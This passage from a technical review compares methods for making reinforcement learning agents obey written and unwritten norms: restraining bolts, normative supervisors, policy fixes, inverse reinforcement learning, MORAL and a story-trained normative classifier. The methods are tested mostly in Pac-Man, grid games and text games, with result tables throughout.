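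On HungryVegetarian, where the permission removes the conflict, DQN recovered and won 89 per cent of its games, but neither algorithm came close to zero violations. The lowest total, from DQN with the alternative punishments, was 0.13 violations per game, about 15 times as many as with the plain ban.

### The duty after a breach

The agents easily learned to stop for a turn after eating a ghost, although contrary-to-duty obligations like this one cause serious trouble in logic. Without norms, the DQN agents failed to stop after more than 90 per cent of the ghosts they ate. With the norm, the DQN agents always stopped, and the PPO agents failed to stop only 0.0032 times per game, or after about 3 in every 1000 ghosts.

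This duty applies immediately, takes a single action and loses Pac-Man very little, and the agent is punished at once for ignoring it. The deadline is simple to write as a formula, but the punishment for missing it may come long after the agent could have prevented it. How hard a norm is to express is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to learn. A contrary-to-duty obligation with a distant deadline, such as a duty to pay compensation by the end of the month, could well be hard both to express and to learn.

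With the duty to stop added, DQN also seemed to do better on the other norms. Its missed deadlines fell from 0.406 to 0.119 per game, and its wins rose from 18 to 77 per cent. This may be because the researchers searched for new punishments for each norm base, so the punishments for missing the deadline and eating ghosts also changed, and the new ones may have suited DQN better. The extra norm itself is unlikely to have made the task easier.

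For the same reason, the table isn't a fair comparison of the two algorithms. On HungryVegan, DQN used punishments chosen for PPO, and a separate search for DQN might have found ones that worked. But DQN had also done much worse in the early trials, when punishments were set by hand, so the search can't fully explain its poor results.

### Learning from pictures

All the published results for agents that learn from pictures are for DQN. The next table compares these agents with the DQN agents that received the 83 features. A violation here means eating a forbidden ghost under the first two norm bases and missing a deadline under Hungry.

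| Norm base | Violations per game, features | Violations per game, pictures | Games won, features (%) | Games won, pictures (%) | Score, features | Score, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | 0.0089 | 0.0009 | 93.1 | 88.1 | 869 | 837 |
| Vegetarian | 0.0528 | 0.1005 | 89.9 | 89.8 | 1214 | 1176 |
| Hungry | 0.1205 | 0.1386 | 82.4 | 65.2 | 1438 | 1260 |

With the plain ban, the agents that learned from pictures ate about one ghost per 1100 games, a tenth as many as the agents given the features. But the picture-trained agents won slightly fewer games.

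With the vegetarian norms, the agents ate almost twice as many forbidden ghosts. Scared ghosts turn a very pale orange or blue, which Neufeld and colleagues say makes them hard to tell apart. Converting the pictures to greyscale probably made this harder, because the colours then differ only in brightness. The agents still ate 1.58 permitted ghosts per game, so they often used the exception.

The Hungry agents met the deadline nearly as often as agents with the features but won far fewer games. The best result was much better than the average, with 0.074 missed deadlines per game, 86 per cent of games won and an average score of 1500. So a network can learn this norm from pictures, but training doesn't reliably produce one that does.

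Agents trained on pictures did not perform well on the other three norm bases, which all combine the deadline with a ban, and the researchers left out the results. On HungryVegan, the pictures may not be the cause, because DQN also failed with the features. That doubt does not apply to HungryVegetarian, which DQN learned fairly well from the features.

### Why delayed punishment is a problem

Neufeld and colleagues attribute the failures to temporal credit assignment, the problem of tracing a late punishment to the choice that caused it. An agent that eats a forbidden ghost is punished in the same step, but one that fails to eat a required ghost is punished only when its score reaches 100, perhaps dozens of steps after it passed a power pellet.

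Each Q-learning correction uses information from only one step ahead, so a punishment at 100 points first lowers the estimate for the step just before it. Later corrections carry the effect back one step at a time to the point where Pac-Man should have gone after a ghost. Meanwhile, the agent quickly learns that eating ghosts is bad and eats fewer of them, so it has fewer chances to learn that eating one early would have prevented the later punishment.

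This may also explain why PPO handles the deadline better. PPO normally estimates an action's advantage from the rewards over many later steps, so a punishment can affect an early choice in a single update. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments did not isolate the difference. Learning from pictures may make the deadline harder still. The features include the exact score, but an agent that learns from small pictures may not be able to tell how close it is to 100.

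To remedy this, Neufeld and colleagues plan to adapt methods such as potential-based reward shaping, which gives the agent part of a reward in advance when it makes progress and takes it back if the progress is lost. For the Hungry norm, the designer could deduct a little of the punishment each time the score rises with no ghost eaten, and return the total as soon as Pac-Man eats one. The agent would then get a signal well before the deadline. The researchers expect that existing techniques would need changes, possibly large ones, to work with norms.

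### Comparison with earlier methods

Only two earlier methods had been tried with comparable norms on deep agents. *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning* (Adam and Eiter, 2025) introduced the policy fix, which replaces a trained agent's next few actions with a plan that avoids violations. *OFTEN-DEEPRL* (Lopez-Miguel, Adam and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that builds such plans into the training of a deep agent. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues reported results for both methods, but only for the Vegan and Vegetarian norms, and Neufeld and colleagues compared their own agents with those results.

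| Method | Vegan: forbidden ghosts per game | Vegan: wins (%) | Vegan: score | Vegetarian: forbidden ghosts per game | Vegetarian: wins (%) | Vegetarian: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRB with PPO | 0.005 | 89 | 839 | 0.024 | 88 | 963 |
| NRB with DQN | 0.009 | 93 | 869 | 0.053 | 90 | 1214 |
| OFTEN-DEEPRL | 0.06 | 89 | 825 | 0.03 | 88 | 1139 |
| Policy fixes | 0.19 | 88 | 793 | 0.05 | 74 | 900 |

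The NRB agents were clearly better at obeying the plain ban on eating ghosts. OFTEN-DEEPRL agents ate about seven times as many ghosts as the DQN agents, and agents using policy fixes ate about 21 times as many.

The older methods did better with the vegetarian norms. OFTEN-DEEPRL ate fewer forbidden ghosts than the DQN agents, and it scored 176 points more than the PPO agents while eating only slightly more forbidden ghosts. Which of the three is best depends on how much a violation matters compared with the score. Policy fixes matched the DQN agents on violations but won far fewer games.

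The NRB agents also had the advantage of training for more steps of play than agents using the two older methods, though each training step took considerably longer with the older methods because of the planning. The older methods also need a model of the game and its norms, whereas an NRB agent needs only the formulas and the facts that appear in them. Neither older method has been shown to handle the deadlines or the duty to stop.

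The results for policy fixes also depend heavily on the maze. In a maze of 20 by 11 squares, Adam and Eiter used the fixes to cut the number of ghosts eaten under the vegan norm from 1.65 to 0.02 per game, while wins rose from 92 to 95 per cent. In a maze of 28 by 27 squares with four ghosts, the best setting resulted in 0.03 ghosts eaten per game and raised wins from 81 to 88 per cent. Both ghost counts are far below the 0.19 in the comparison. The agents in the larger mazes had more room to avoid ghosts and were less inclined to eat them to begin with. The comparison therefore shows which method did best in one small maze, and the order could be different elsewhere.

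### What the averages can hide

An average does not show how violations are distributed. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed up to 25 points of safety cost per game. If it incurs none in 90 of 100 games and 100 points in each of the other 10, its average is 10, which is within the limit, even though its cost in one game out of ten is four times the limit.

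They then tested five standard algorithms for safe reinforcement learning on three simulated navigation tasks. In the worst tenth of games, the average cost was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Most of these agents also exceeded the limit on average, so an ordinary evaluation would have shown the problem. But on one task, one algorithm had an acceptable average cost of 19 across all games and 139 in the worst tenth.

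For the plain ban in Pac-Man, violations are so rare that bad games are a smaller concern. The DQN agents ate 0.0089 ghosts per game on average. Even if all of these fell within the worst tenth of games, the average in those games would be only 0.089.

Differences between policies could matter more, because anyone who used such an agent would probably use one policy, not 20. If 19 of the 20 policies never ate a ghost and the last ate 0.178 per game, the average would still be 0.0089, but a person using the last policy would see a violation about every six games. Schiehl's results show that violations can be concentrated like this. In the miniature maze, one of five identically trained agents accounted for all six ghosts eaten. The agents' win rates also ranged from 87 to 100 per cent.

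A developer can test several policies and keep the best, but even a perfect test record doesn't prove that an agent will never break the norm. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a limit on the expected cost does not guarantee that every run stays within it, and that researchers can only estimate the expected cost from a finite number of runs. If a policy commits no violations in 10,000 independent games, its true violation rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Neufeld and colleagues have published their code and trained models, so other researchers can check how much the individual policies differ.

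## What is gained by checking or correcting the agent with explicit rules?

A trained agent can pass every test and still break a norm later, and its network contains no rule that anyone could read or correct. Some researchers therefore keep the norms in a separate program that checks the agent's actions. If a norm changes, the designer can edit the program instead of retraining the agent.

### The normative supervisor

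Neufeld, Bartocci, Ciabattoni and Governatori introduced such a program, the normative supervisor, in 2021. It uses defeasible deontic logic, a logic of duties whose rules allow exceptions. The traffic rule about turning right at a red light can illustrate its parts:

- A strict rule always holds, such as "turning right counts as proceeding".
- A defeasible rule holds unless something overrides it, such as "do not proceed at a red light".
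- A defeater blocks a defeasible rule but does not require anything itself. The permission to turn right when it is safe works this way.

If two defeasible rules conflict, a priority between them determines which one applies. Strict rules can also define vague terms. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld (2022) suggests a rule for a self-driving car under which moving within one metre of another object counts as unsafe.

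Before each action, the supervisor goes through four steps:

1. It turns the labels of the current state into facts, such as the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts.
2. It adds the norms as rules, along with the rule that the agent can take only one action at a time.
3. A theorem prover called SPINdle derives which actions are forbidden.
4. The supervisor removes those actions, and the agent takes the remaining action with the highest Q-value.

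When every action is forbidden, the supervisor counts how many applicable rules each action conflicts with and keeps the actions with the fewest conflicts, the "lesser evil". The supervisor needs only the rules and a labelling function, not a model of how the game works.

The rules can start from an abstract duty. In the 2022 experiments, Pac-Man had to be benevolent at all times. Further rules stated that eating a person is not benevolent, that eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person, and that moving onto a scared ghost's square counts as eating it. The prover can derive from these rules that a particular move north is forbidden.

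### What happens when a trained agent is only filtered

Neufeld first tested the supervisor on a tabular agent in the miniature maze of 5 by 3 squares. The agent had trained for 9000 games without norms, and the supervisor then filtered its actions in 1000 test games. The agent ate no ghosts, but its win rate fell from 68.5 to 46.6 per cent and its average score from 442 to 25. Only about 170 of the lost points came from not eating ghosts. Most of the rest came from losing more games, since a win adds 500 points and a loss subtracts 500.

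Filtering has this effect because the agent chose its route without taking the norms into account. Neufeld compares the agent to a self-driving car that plans a route along a private road. The supervisor stops the car at the entrance, and the car has to turn back, although it could have taken a permitted route from the start. Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, adds that if the street leading there is one-way, the car must break one rule or another. So a filter that checks only the next action can let the agent reach a situation where a violation is unavoidable.

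### Using the prover during training

Norm-guided learning is Neufeld's answer to this problem. During training, the agent receives a second reward alongside the one for the task:

R_N(s, a) = −1 if the prover derives that action a is forbidden in state s, and 0 otherwise

The agent learns separate Q-values for the task and for compliance. It can add them, with a weight on compliance, or order them lexicographically, with compliance first.

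Neufeld proved that the size of the punishment does not affect which policies are the most compliant. Doubling it doubles every policy's expected punishment, so the policy with the lowest total stays the same. The designer therefore does not have to work out how large the punishment should be if the agent puts compliance strictly first. If the agent instead adds the values for compliance and the task together, the designer must still choose a weight for compliance that is large enough to outweigh the gains from a violation.

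The next table compares training and filtering in two mazes. The larger maze has two ghosts, so the agent there used a weighted sum of features, such as the distance to a ghost, instead of a lookup table. This is a simple form of approximation, not a deep network.

| Training | Filtered in test games | Small maze: games won (%) | Small maze: score | Small maze: ghosts per game | Larger maze: games won (%) | Larger maze: score | Larger maze: ghosts per game |
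|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 68.5 | 442 | 0.851 | 90.8 | 1546 | 1.669 |
| Ordinary | yes | 46.6 | 25 | 0 | 91.1 | 1216 | 0.043 |
| Norm-guided | no | 82.0 | 434 | 0.142 | 91.9 | 1228 | 0.034 |
| Norm-guided | yes | 86.3 | 448 | 0.001 | 90.4 | 1204 | 0.021 |

In the small maze, the combination was clearly best. The agent won more games than one without norms, so it scored as much even though it could not earn the 200 points for the ghost. It committed one violation in 1000 games, when Pac-Man accidentally ran into the ghost just as he ate the power pellet.

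In the larger maze, filtering changed the share of games won by at most 1.5 percentage points. The severe loss in the small maze may therefore be due more to its 15-square grid than to filtering in general. Neufeld concludes that norm-guided learning also prevented violations better than filtering did, but the difference, 34 ghosts eaten against 43 in 1000 games, could easily be chance. The remaining violations under the filter probably occurred when Pac-Man was trapped between two scared ghosts and had to eat one. An agent trained with the norms can learn to avoid some of these traps.

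### When the agent cannot represent the rule

The filter can enforce a norm that depends on information missing from the agent's features. In the larger maze, the norms allowed eating blue ghosts but not orange ones. One of the agent's features counted the ghosts within one step without distinguishing their colours, so the norm-guided agent couldn't learn the exception for blue ghosts and ate only 0.018 of them per game. With the same features, an ordinary agent under the filter ate 0.831 blue ghosts per game and no orange ones, because the supervisor received the colours separately. When Neufeld gave the norm-guided agent a separate feature for each colour, it ate 0.813 blue ghosts per game, but also 20 orange ones in 1000 games.

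Ranking compliance strictly first caused a different failure. In the small maze, ranking produced the same behaviour as weighting. In the larger one, the ranked agent stayed in its starting position, where it could not violate a norm.

Schiehl combined norm-guided learning with ranked objectives in deep agents that played in both the miniature maze and a larger one. A strict ranking is riskier with a network than with a small table, because small errors in the network's estimates of compliance can determine which actions remain after the first comparison, whereas the table's estimates can become almost exact.

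### Duties after a breach

Norm-guided learning in its 2022 form punishes every forbidden action equally, so it cannot teach a contrary-to-duty obligation. Suppose an agent ought to do a, and ought to do b if it doesn't do a. Since it can take only one action at a time, the duty to do a forbids every other action, including b. The agent therefore receives the same punishment for doing b as for doing neither a nor b.

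Neufeld therefore proposed counting violations. A violation now occurs whenever the prover can derive that something is obligatory but cannot derive that it is the case. When bandits attack the pacifist merchant in a dangerous square, fighting counts as two violations (being in the square and not negotiating) and handing over the goods counts as one, so the agent can learn to prefer handing them over. But counting treats all violations as equally serious, whereas the restraining bolts that Neufeld and colleagues introduced the same year can give each norm its own punishment.

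The new definition also covers omissions and indirect violations. For example, a hospital may forbid staff to violate patient privacy and state elsewhere that opening a certain file counts as a privacy violation. Opening the file breaks the prohibition only because of that second statement. The earlier supervisor could handle such cases only if the designer rewrote the statement as a further prohibition.

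Running a theorem prover at every step also slows down training. Neufeld addresses this with a "normative filter", a function that stores the prover's conclusions for the agent to look up.

### Policy fixes

A supervisor that considers one action at a time cannot detect when an action will lead to norm violations later. The policy fix of Adam and Eiter evaluates several steps ahead. For each possible change to the agent's behaviour, it adds up the penalties for future norm violations in the worst case, then selects the change with the lowest total. If several are tied, it chooses the one closest to the agent's own ranking of actions.

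Planning exactly for the whole future would take far too much computation, so the program plans only k steps ahead and then plans again. It uses answer set programming, in which a programmer states the conditions that a solution must meet and a solver searches for one. One part of the program proposes a sequence of actions, and another checks whether anything the environment does could make that sequence violate a norm.

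Planning like this requires a model of which actions are possible, what they lead to, and how everything else in the world can move. The supervisor corresponds to planning only one step ahead.

Adam and Eiter tested the method in Gardener, a grid game in which the agent must reach a target without killing plants or frogs. The frogs move unpredictably. The original agent had learned only to reach the target quickly. The table shows results on 100-by-100 grids, including the average planning time per step. The "view" is how many squares around the agent the planner takes into account.

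| Planning | 1000 plants: plants killed | Time per step (ms) | 250 plants, 250 frogs: plants / frogs killed | Time per step (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | – | 4.00 / 2.80 | – |
| 1 step, view of 3 | 6.0 | 179 | 2.02 / 1.24 | 284 |
| 6 steps, view of 3 | 3.5 | 283 | 0.86 / 0.64 | 1438 |
| 6 steps, view of 5 | 2.7 | 411 | 1.02 / 0.66 | 6528 |

Looking one step ahead prevented about half of the deaths, and looking six steps ahead prevented many more. With frogs on the map, however, looking six steps ahead took over four times as long and brought no benefit. Carrying out two planned steps before planning again roughly halved the time and made little difference to compliance.

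Pac-Man gives more direct evidence that planning ahead avoids the losses from filtering. In the maze of 28 by 27 squares, planning six steps ahead under the ban on eating ghosts raised wins from 81 to 88 per cent. Planning only one step ahead, with the same view of five squares, reduced wins to 78 per cent, and Pac-Man ate three times as many ghosts. Planning took at most 54 milliseconds per step on average.

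The method works with any policy that ranks its actions. Adam and Eiter applied it to a router in a simulated computer network. The router stored up to 18 items and discarded whichever had gone unused the longest. The norms forbade keeping news items for more than 10 time steps and discarding government content less than 20 steps old. In one scenario, violations of the first norm fell from 2352 to 128 and violations of the second from 99 to 0, but the router could answer only 7 requests from storage instead of 10. In another scenario, violations of the second norm fell only from 95 to 88, because requests for government content filled the storage and made violations unavoidable.

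These norms apply at every time step, so the tests do not cover duties with a deadline. Schmitt (2025) combined Q-learning with a similar planner in an extended version of the grid game FrozenLake to study norm conflicts and duties that arise after a breach.

### Teaching the plans to a deep agent

Adam and Eiter describe policy fixes as a temporary measure until the agent can be retrained. OFTEN-DEEPRL, by Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, uses the planner's corrections for this retraining, fine-tuning a deep agent on them as demonstrations. The agent can then learn to choose the compliant action itself, and can do so in similar situations that the planner never corrected.

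A planner with a short horizon intervenes when a violation is near, whereas a trained agent can adjust its behaviour much earlier. But a network then again makes the final decision, and it may make a mistake that the planner would have caught.

### Setting a limit during training

In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) make the norm a limit on which policies the agent may adopt. The limit is a probability requirement, such as "with a probability of at least 85 per cent, reach the goal without first entering a hazard". Their algorithm starts with a policy that meets the limit, then goes through the states one at a time and switches to a more rewarding action only if the policy still meets the limit. The algorithm requires the exact probability of every outcome.

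Makarova and Abbas present a proof that the algorithm's final policy meets the limit and cannot be improved by any single permitted switch. The proof appears to have a gap, because the algorithm checks the probability of success from the state where the agent switches, not from the start. Suppose the limit is 50 per cent and the agent has an even chance of reaching a junction from which it always succeeds. At the junction, the algorithm would allow an action that earns more reward but succeeds only half the time. The probability of success from the start would then be only 25 per cent.

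Even without this problem, the algorithm may not find the best policy within the limit. The tests used two decision problems, one with four states and one with six. On the six-state problem, the algorithm got stuck on an inferior policy. Adding random switches helped, but with the hazard limit in place, at most 42 of 100 runs found the best policy.

### Legal reasoning with imperfect perception

All the checkers so far receive correct facts from a game program. Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, tested what happens when the facts come from a camera. A simulated robot arm had to push a cube across a 3-by-3 grid without entering the centre. The rules, written in defeasible deontic logic, also permitted entry after a visit to a checkpoint and required leaving the centre after an illegal entry.

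The robot, which was not a reinforcement learning agent, planned each push with a learned world model, a network that predicts the result of an action. Small additional networks estimated the cube's position from the prediction. One version of the robot discarded every push that it predicted would be illegal. This version obeyed the law in 64.7 per cent of 400 runs, about six times as often as a robot that ignored the law, but it reached its goal in only 66.2 per cent, compared with 99.8 per cent for the other robot.

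Most of the violations came from errors in perception, not in the legal reasoning. When the researchers gave the robot the cube's true position, it complied in 93 per cent of runs. Without the true position, keeping a four-centimetre safety margin around the cube raised compliance to 88.7 per cent, and the robot also reached its goal more often. Errors also caused false alarms. The duty to leave the centre came into force 129 times, but in 68 of those cases the cube was not in the centre.

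The rule "do not enter the centre" was also ambiguous. When the researchers rescored the same runs under different interpretations, compliance was 65.5 per cent if no part of the cube could ever cross the line, but 97.8 per cent if only the midpoint of a cube at rest counted. Writing a rule in logic doesn't settle such questions. A restraining bolt would have the same problems, because its automata also depend on a labelling function. With a bolt, though, a false reading during training would punish the agent for something it hadn't done.

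### What each method needs and guarantees

All of these methods require someone to write down the norms. They differ in what else they need and in how much work remains after training.

| Method | Needs besides written norms | Extra work at each step after training | Norms it can handle | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normative supervisor | Correct facts | One run of the prover | Exceptions, definitions, conflicts, duties after a breach | No forbidden action if a permitted one is available |
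| Norm-guided learning | Correct facts during training | None | Exceptions and definitions; duties after a breach if it counts violations | Best compliant policy, if one exists and the agent learns it exactly |
| Policy fixes | A model of the world and a ranking of actions | Planning several steps | Norms that apply at every step, with penalties when they conflict | In the strict version, the lowest worst-case penalty over the planned steps |
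| OFTEN-DEEPRL | A model of the world during training | None | A ban and an exception in the Pac-Man tests | None for the trained network |
| Constrained policy improvement | All outcome probabilities | None | Minimum probabilities of reaching or avoiding something | A locally best policy within the limit, subject to the gap above |
| Legal planner | A learned world model and networks that read facts from it | 16.6 ms for the law, 12.5 s for planning | Exceptions, conflicts, duties after a breach | None when perception is wrong |

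The supervisor gives the most useful guarantee to anyone accountable for an agent's behaviour, because the guarantee holds for each action, regardless of how well the agent has learned. The supervisor also records which rule applied to which facts. Waldner and colleagues could separate errors of perception from errors of reasoning only because their system kept such a record.

Neufeld's results favour using a filter on an agent that has already learned the norms, but they come from experiments with tabular and linear agents. The design would also allow this combination with a deep agent. A DQN agent ranks its actions by value, so it can take the highest-ranked action that the filter permits. For PPO, a filter could set the probability of a forbidden action to exactly zero, which training alone rarely does.

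Deep agents already obey the plain ban almost perfectly. They struggle mainly with the deadline, and a supervisor that filters single actions helps little with that. If Pac-Man must eat a ghost before the score reaches 100, no move violates this duty while the score is still well below 100. The supervisor could forbid only the last pellet before the deadline, and Pac-Man would then wander around the maze without having learned to look for a ghost.

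## Can an agent learn norms that nobody has written down for it?

The methods described so far all require someone to write the norms down, but many of the norms people live by are unwritten, such as how close to stand to a stranger or when to wave another driver through. An agent that has to fit in with people may need to learn such norms from other evidence. Researchers have tried recordings of good behaviour, people's answers to questions, written stories, and the sanctions that agents impose on each other.

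### Working backwards from good behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning takes recorded behaviour and searches for a reward that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that maximises a given reward. If drivers brake at a crossing even when they are in a hurry, a reward that penalises driving through explains this better than one that only favours speed.

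Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, tried this with the ban on eating ghosts in Pac-Man. They gave the agent 100 recorded games in which Pac-Man avoided eating ghosts, but didn't tell it about the ban. The player in these games was another trained agent, which lost 1000 points for each ghost it ate. The researchers made 3 per cent of its moves random to imitate human error.

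The method assumes that the hidden reward is a weighted sum of pellets eaten, ghosts eaten, winning and losing. The algorithm proposes weights, trains a policy on them, and compares how often this policy and the demonstrator eat pellets, eat ghosts, win and lose. It then adjusts the weights to bring the policy's frequencies closer to the demonstrator's. This produces several candidate sets of weights, and the designer picks one after looking at the behaviour each leads to.

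The table compares the game's real rewards with the inferred ones. The inferred rewards are rescaled so that the absolute values in each column add up to 1210, as they do for the real rewards.

| Event | Real reward | Inferred from games played for points | Inferred from games that avoid eating ghosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating a pellet | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| Winning | 500 | 122 | 53 |
| Eating a ghost | 200 | 249 | −930 |
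| Losing | −500 | −837 | −225 |

The last column shows that the method detected the ban. The column before it is from a check in which the demonstrator played only for points. There, the inferred reward makes a ghost worth twice as much as a win, although in the real game a ghost is worth less than half as much as a win. Noothigattu and colleagues still consider the two rewards almost equivalent, because they lead to almost the same best policy. Many different rewards can explain the same games, so an inferred weight is a poor measure of how much the demonstrator cared about something. Two rewards that agree on the recorded games may also lead to different behaviour in situations that the recordings don't cover.

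An agent trained on the inferred reward averaged 0.03 ghosts eaten and 1269 points per game. The maximum score without eating ghosts was about 1370.

### Switching between obeying and winning

People who demonstrate a norm may be poor players, and an agent that copies them closely would inherit their weaknesses. Noothigattu and colleagues therefore trained a second policy on the game's real rewards and added an "orchestrator", which decides before every move which of the two policies to use. It learns from a blend of both rewards:

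λ × (inferred reward + inferred value of the next state) + (1 − λ) × (game reward + game value of the next state)

The values of the next state are discounted as usual. The designer chooses λ, which is 0 for an agent that only plays to win and 1 for one that only follows the demonstrations.

The orchestrator's only information about the game was the distance to the nearest scared ghost. With moderate values of λ, it learned to use the winning policy until Pac-Man ate a power pellet, the compliant policy while any ghost was scared, and then the winning policy again. This makes sense because Pac-Man can only break the ban while a ghost is scared. The switching also lets an observer see which policy is in control at any moment.

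The agent learned the norm from examples, but whether it obeyed depended on λ, which the designer chose. With λ up to 0.215, the agent ate many ghosts, and from 0.22 it ate almost none.

The designers also helped the agent by making the number of ghosts eaten one of the four quantities in the hidden reward. The algorithm only had to find the sign and size of that count's weight. It could not have learned a ban on eating only orange ghosts, because the count didn't distinguish colours.

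*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) re-examines this experiment and presumes that the researchers consider Pac-Man ethical to the extent that it eats no ghosts. But the inferred reward also includes the demonstrator's interest in pellets and winning. Inverse reinforcement learning recovers whatever the demonstrator was pursuing, without distinguishing norms from personal goals.

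This experiment used weighted sums of features, and its demonstrations all came from one source. Later work used deep networks and demonstrations from more than one source.

### Combining experts who disagree

*MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) trains a deep agent on demonstrations from several experts with different priorities. The method first infers a separate reward for each expert by training one network to imitate the expert and another to distinguish the imitation from the expert's own behavior. The second network contains a reward function that learns to assign high values to steps typical of the expert, so nobody has to list the relevant features in advance.

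The agent then has several rewards and must decide how much weight to give each. It trains with PPO on a weighted sum and from time to time shows a person two of its recent games. The person says which one is better, and the agent updates its beliefs about the weights. The method assumes that the person prefers game A to game B with probability

e^R(A) ÷ (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

where R is the weighted total for a game. Suppose that A is worth 2 and B is worth 1 if helping people has a high weight, and that these values are reversed if it has a low weight. The high weight then predicts a 73 per cent chance that the person chooses A, and the low weight predicts 27 per cent. If the person does choose A, the high weight becomes 2.7 times as credible as before, relative to the low one. Neither is ruled out, so later answers can correct a careless one.

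To keep the number of questions small, the agent picks pairs of games whose comparison will be informative whichever answer it gets.

One test took place in a burning room with six lost people and a fire extinguisher. The agent's own reward came from using the extinguisher. It learned about helping people from 50 demonstrations, and the answers to its questions always favoured the game in which it rescued more people, with time at the extinguisher as a tie-breaker. After 10 questions, it consistently rescued all six people. After 25, it rescued 5.76 on average but spent more time at the extinguisher, about 40 of the 75 steps.

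An older method that learns the whole reward from comparisons needed 1000 answers to rescue 5.62 people, and its agent spent only about 12 steps at the extinguisher. MORAL had an advantage over this method because it also had the demonstrations and could use the reward for fighting the fire.

### A norm that nobody mentioned

In the other test of MORAL, the agent delivered packages on a larger grid, where it could also help people and clean dirty tiles. One expert demonstrated helping and another cleaning. There wasn't enough time to do everything, so the two experts' norms conflicted. Peschl and colleagues varied the desired ratio of deliveries, help and cleaning. After 25 questions per run, most agents came close to the ratio they were meant to learn.

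The grid also contained vases, which broke if the agent stepped on them. None of the questions were about vases, but both experts had walked around them, and the agent often learned to do the same. It broke more vases when the answers put more weight on deliveries, because the researchers' hand-written delivery reward did not account for vases.

In a further experiment, the researchers left out the delivery reward and answered 25 questions maliciously, always preferring the game with more broken vases. The agent still broke fewer vases as training went on. Both rewards it had inferred discouraged breaking vases, so no mixture of them could encourage it.

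This protects the agent against a malicious person only if the expert demonstrators behaved well. If both had trampled on the vases, a well-meaning person could not have corrected the agent by answering questions.

Errors in the answers were a bigger problem. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the answers with random ones, the agents' behaviour moved sharply away from the desired ratios. Programs provided all the demonstrations and answers in these tests, and real people would probably be less consistent. Training a new agent from scratch on the inferred rewards also gave worse results, which Peschl and colleagues take as a sign that the rewards depend on the situations that came up during learning.

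MORAL also leaves one person to settle the disagreement between the experts, although that person answers questions instead of setting numerical weights.

### Learning from a children's comic

Demonstrations have to come from a task like the agent's own, and they take a lot of work to collect. Stories about good and bad behaviour already exist in large numbers. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) uses *Goofus and Gallant*, an American comic strip about two boys. Goofus always behaves badly and Gallant always behaves well, so every sentence about them is already labelled as good or bad behaviour.

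Members of the team had earlier trained a language model on these sentences to classify behaviour as normative or non-normative. It was up to 90 per cent accurate on the comic. Without further training, it was 83 and 85 per cent accurate on two other collections of text. They call such a model a normative prior, because an agent can use it before it has experienced any of the norms in its own task.

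Al Nahian and colleagues tested the classifier in three text games, in which a deep agent reads a description and chooses from a list of actions:

- In the playground game, a child gets ready for a sports match and can help or annoy teammates along the way.
- In the superhero game, the agent has to stop a bank robbery. Beating an informant and shooting the robbers is quicker than doing the informant a favour and persuading the robbers to surrender.
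- In the clerk game, the agent works in a post office and earns points for stamping forms. Each time it helps someone, one of the forms stops being worth anything.

The researchers compared two ways of using the classifier. The simpler one multiplies the task reward by the classifier's score for the chosen action. The other, called policy shaping, multiplies the network's score for each available action by the classifier's score for that action before the agent chooses, and leaves the reward unchanged.

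In the playground and superhero games, every agent learned to earn the full task reward, so behaving well didn't lower the agents' scores. In the superhero game, an ordinary agent took the violent shortcut. Agents with adjusted rewards almost always took the peaceful route, and the agent with policy shaping usually did.

The clerk game was harder because helping reduced the score. The agents with adjusted rewards hardly ever helped anyone. Al Nahian and colleagues think the extra reward was too small to make up for the lost forms. Multiplying the reward may be part of the problem, because an action that earns no task reward still earns nothing after multiplication. The agent with policy shaping did help, but it gave up about 60 per cent of the highest task score. The researchers report that it behaved two to six times as normatively as the others throughout training.

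That figure depends on how they classified actions. They counted actions on the shortest path to the goal as task actions, and nearly all others that didn't lose the game as normative. Read literally, this definition would make annoying a teammate in the playground game normative. The problem matters less in the clerk game, which had no clearly bad actions, but even there, wandering off to examine an object might count as normative.

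The published formula for policy shaping doesn't always push the agent towards the actions that the classifier prefers, because it multiplies the network's scores for actions, which can be negative. If an action has a score of −2, multiplying by a favourable 3 gives −6, which makes the action less likely. Multiplying by a less favourable 0.5 gives −1, which makes it more likely.

### How wording changes the verdict

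The classifier labels sentences, and people can describe the same action in many ways. Al Nahian and colleagues asked 50 online workers to describe the actions and used three descriptions of each action. The table gives the classifier's average confidence for some of them.

| Action | Normative | Non-normative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help teammates | 0.363 | 0.200 | 0.163 |
| Annoy teammates | 0.345 | 0.218 | 0.127 |
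| Capture robbers | 0.310 | 0.275 | 0.035 |
| Shoot robbers | 0.324 | 0.289 | 0.035 |
| Persuade robbers to surrender | 0.309 | 0.294 | 0.015 |
| Beat informant | 0.266 | 0.290 | −0.024 |
| Go south | 0.279 | 0.365 | −0.086 |

The classifier barely distinguished helping teammates from annoying them, and it rated shooting the robbers above persuading them to surrender. It rated walking south the worst of the actions in this list. Its 90 per cent accuracy on the comic is evidently a poor guide to how well it judges short descriptions of actions in a game.

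These errors changed what the agents learned. With two of the three sets of descriptions, an agent in the superhero game strongly preferred the peaceful actions. With the third, the classifier got some of the actions the wrong way round, and the agent learned a mixture of peaceful and violent behaviour.

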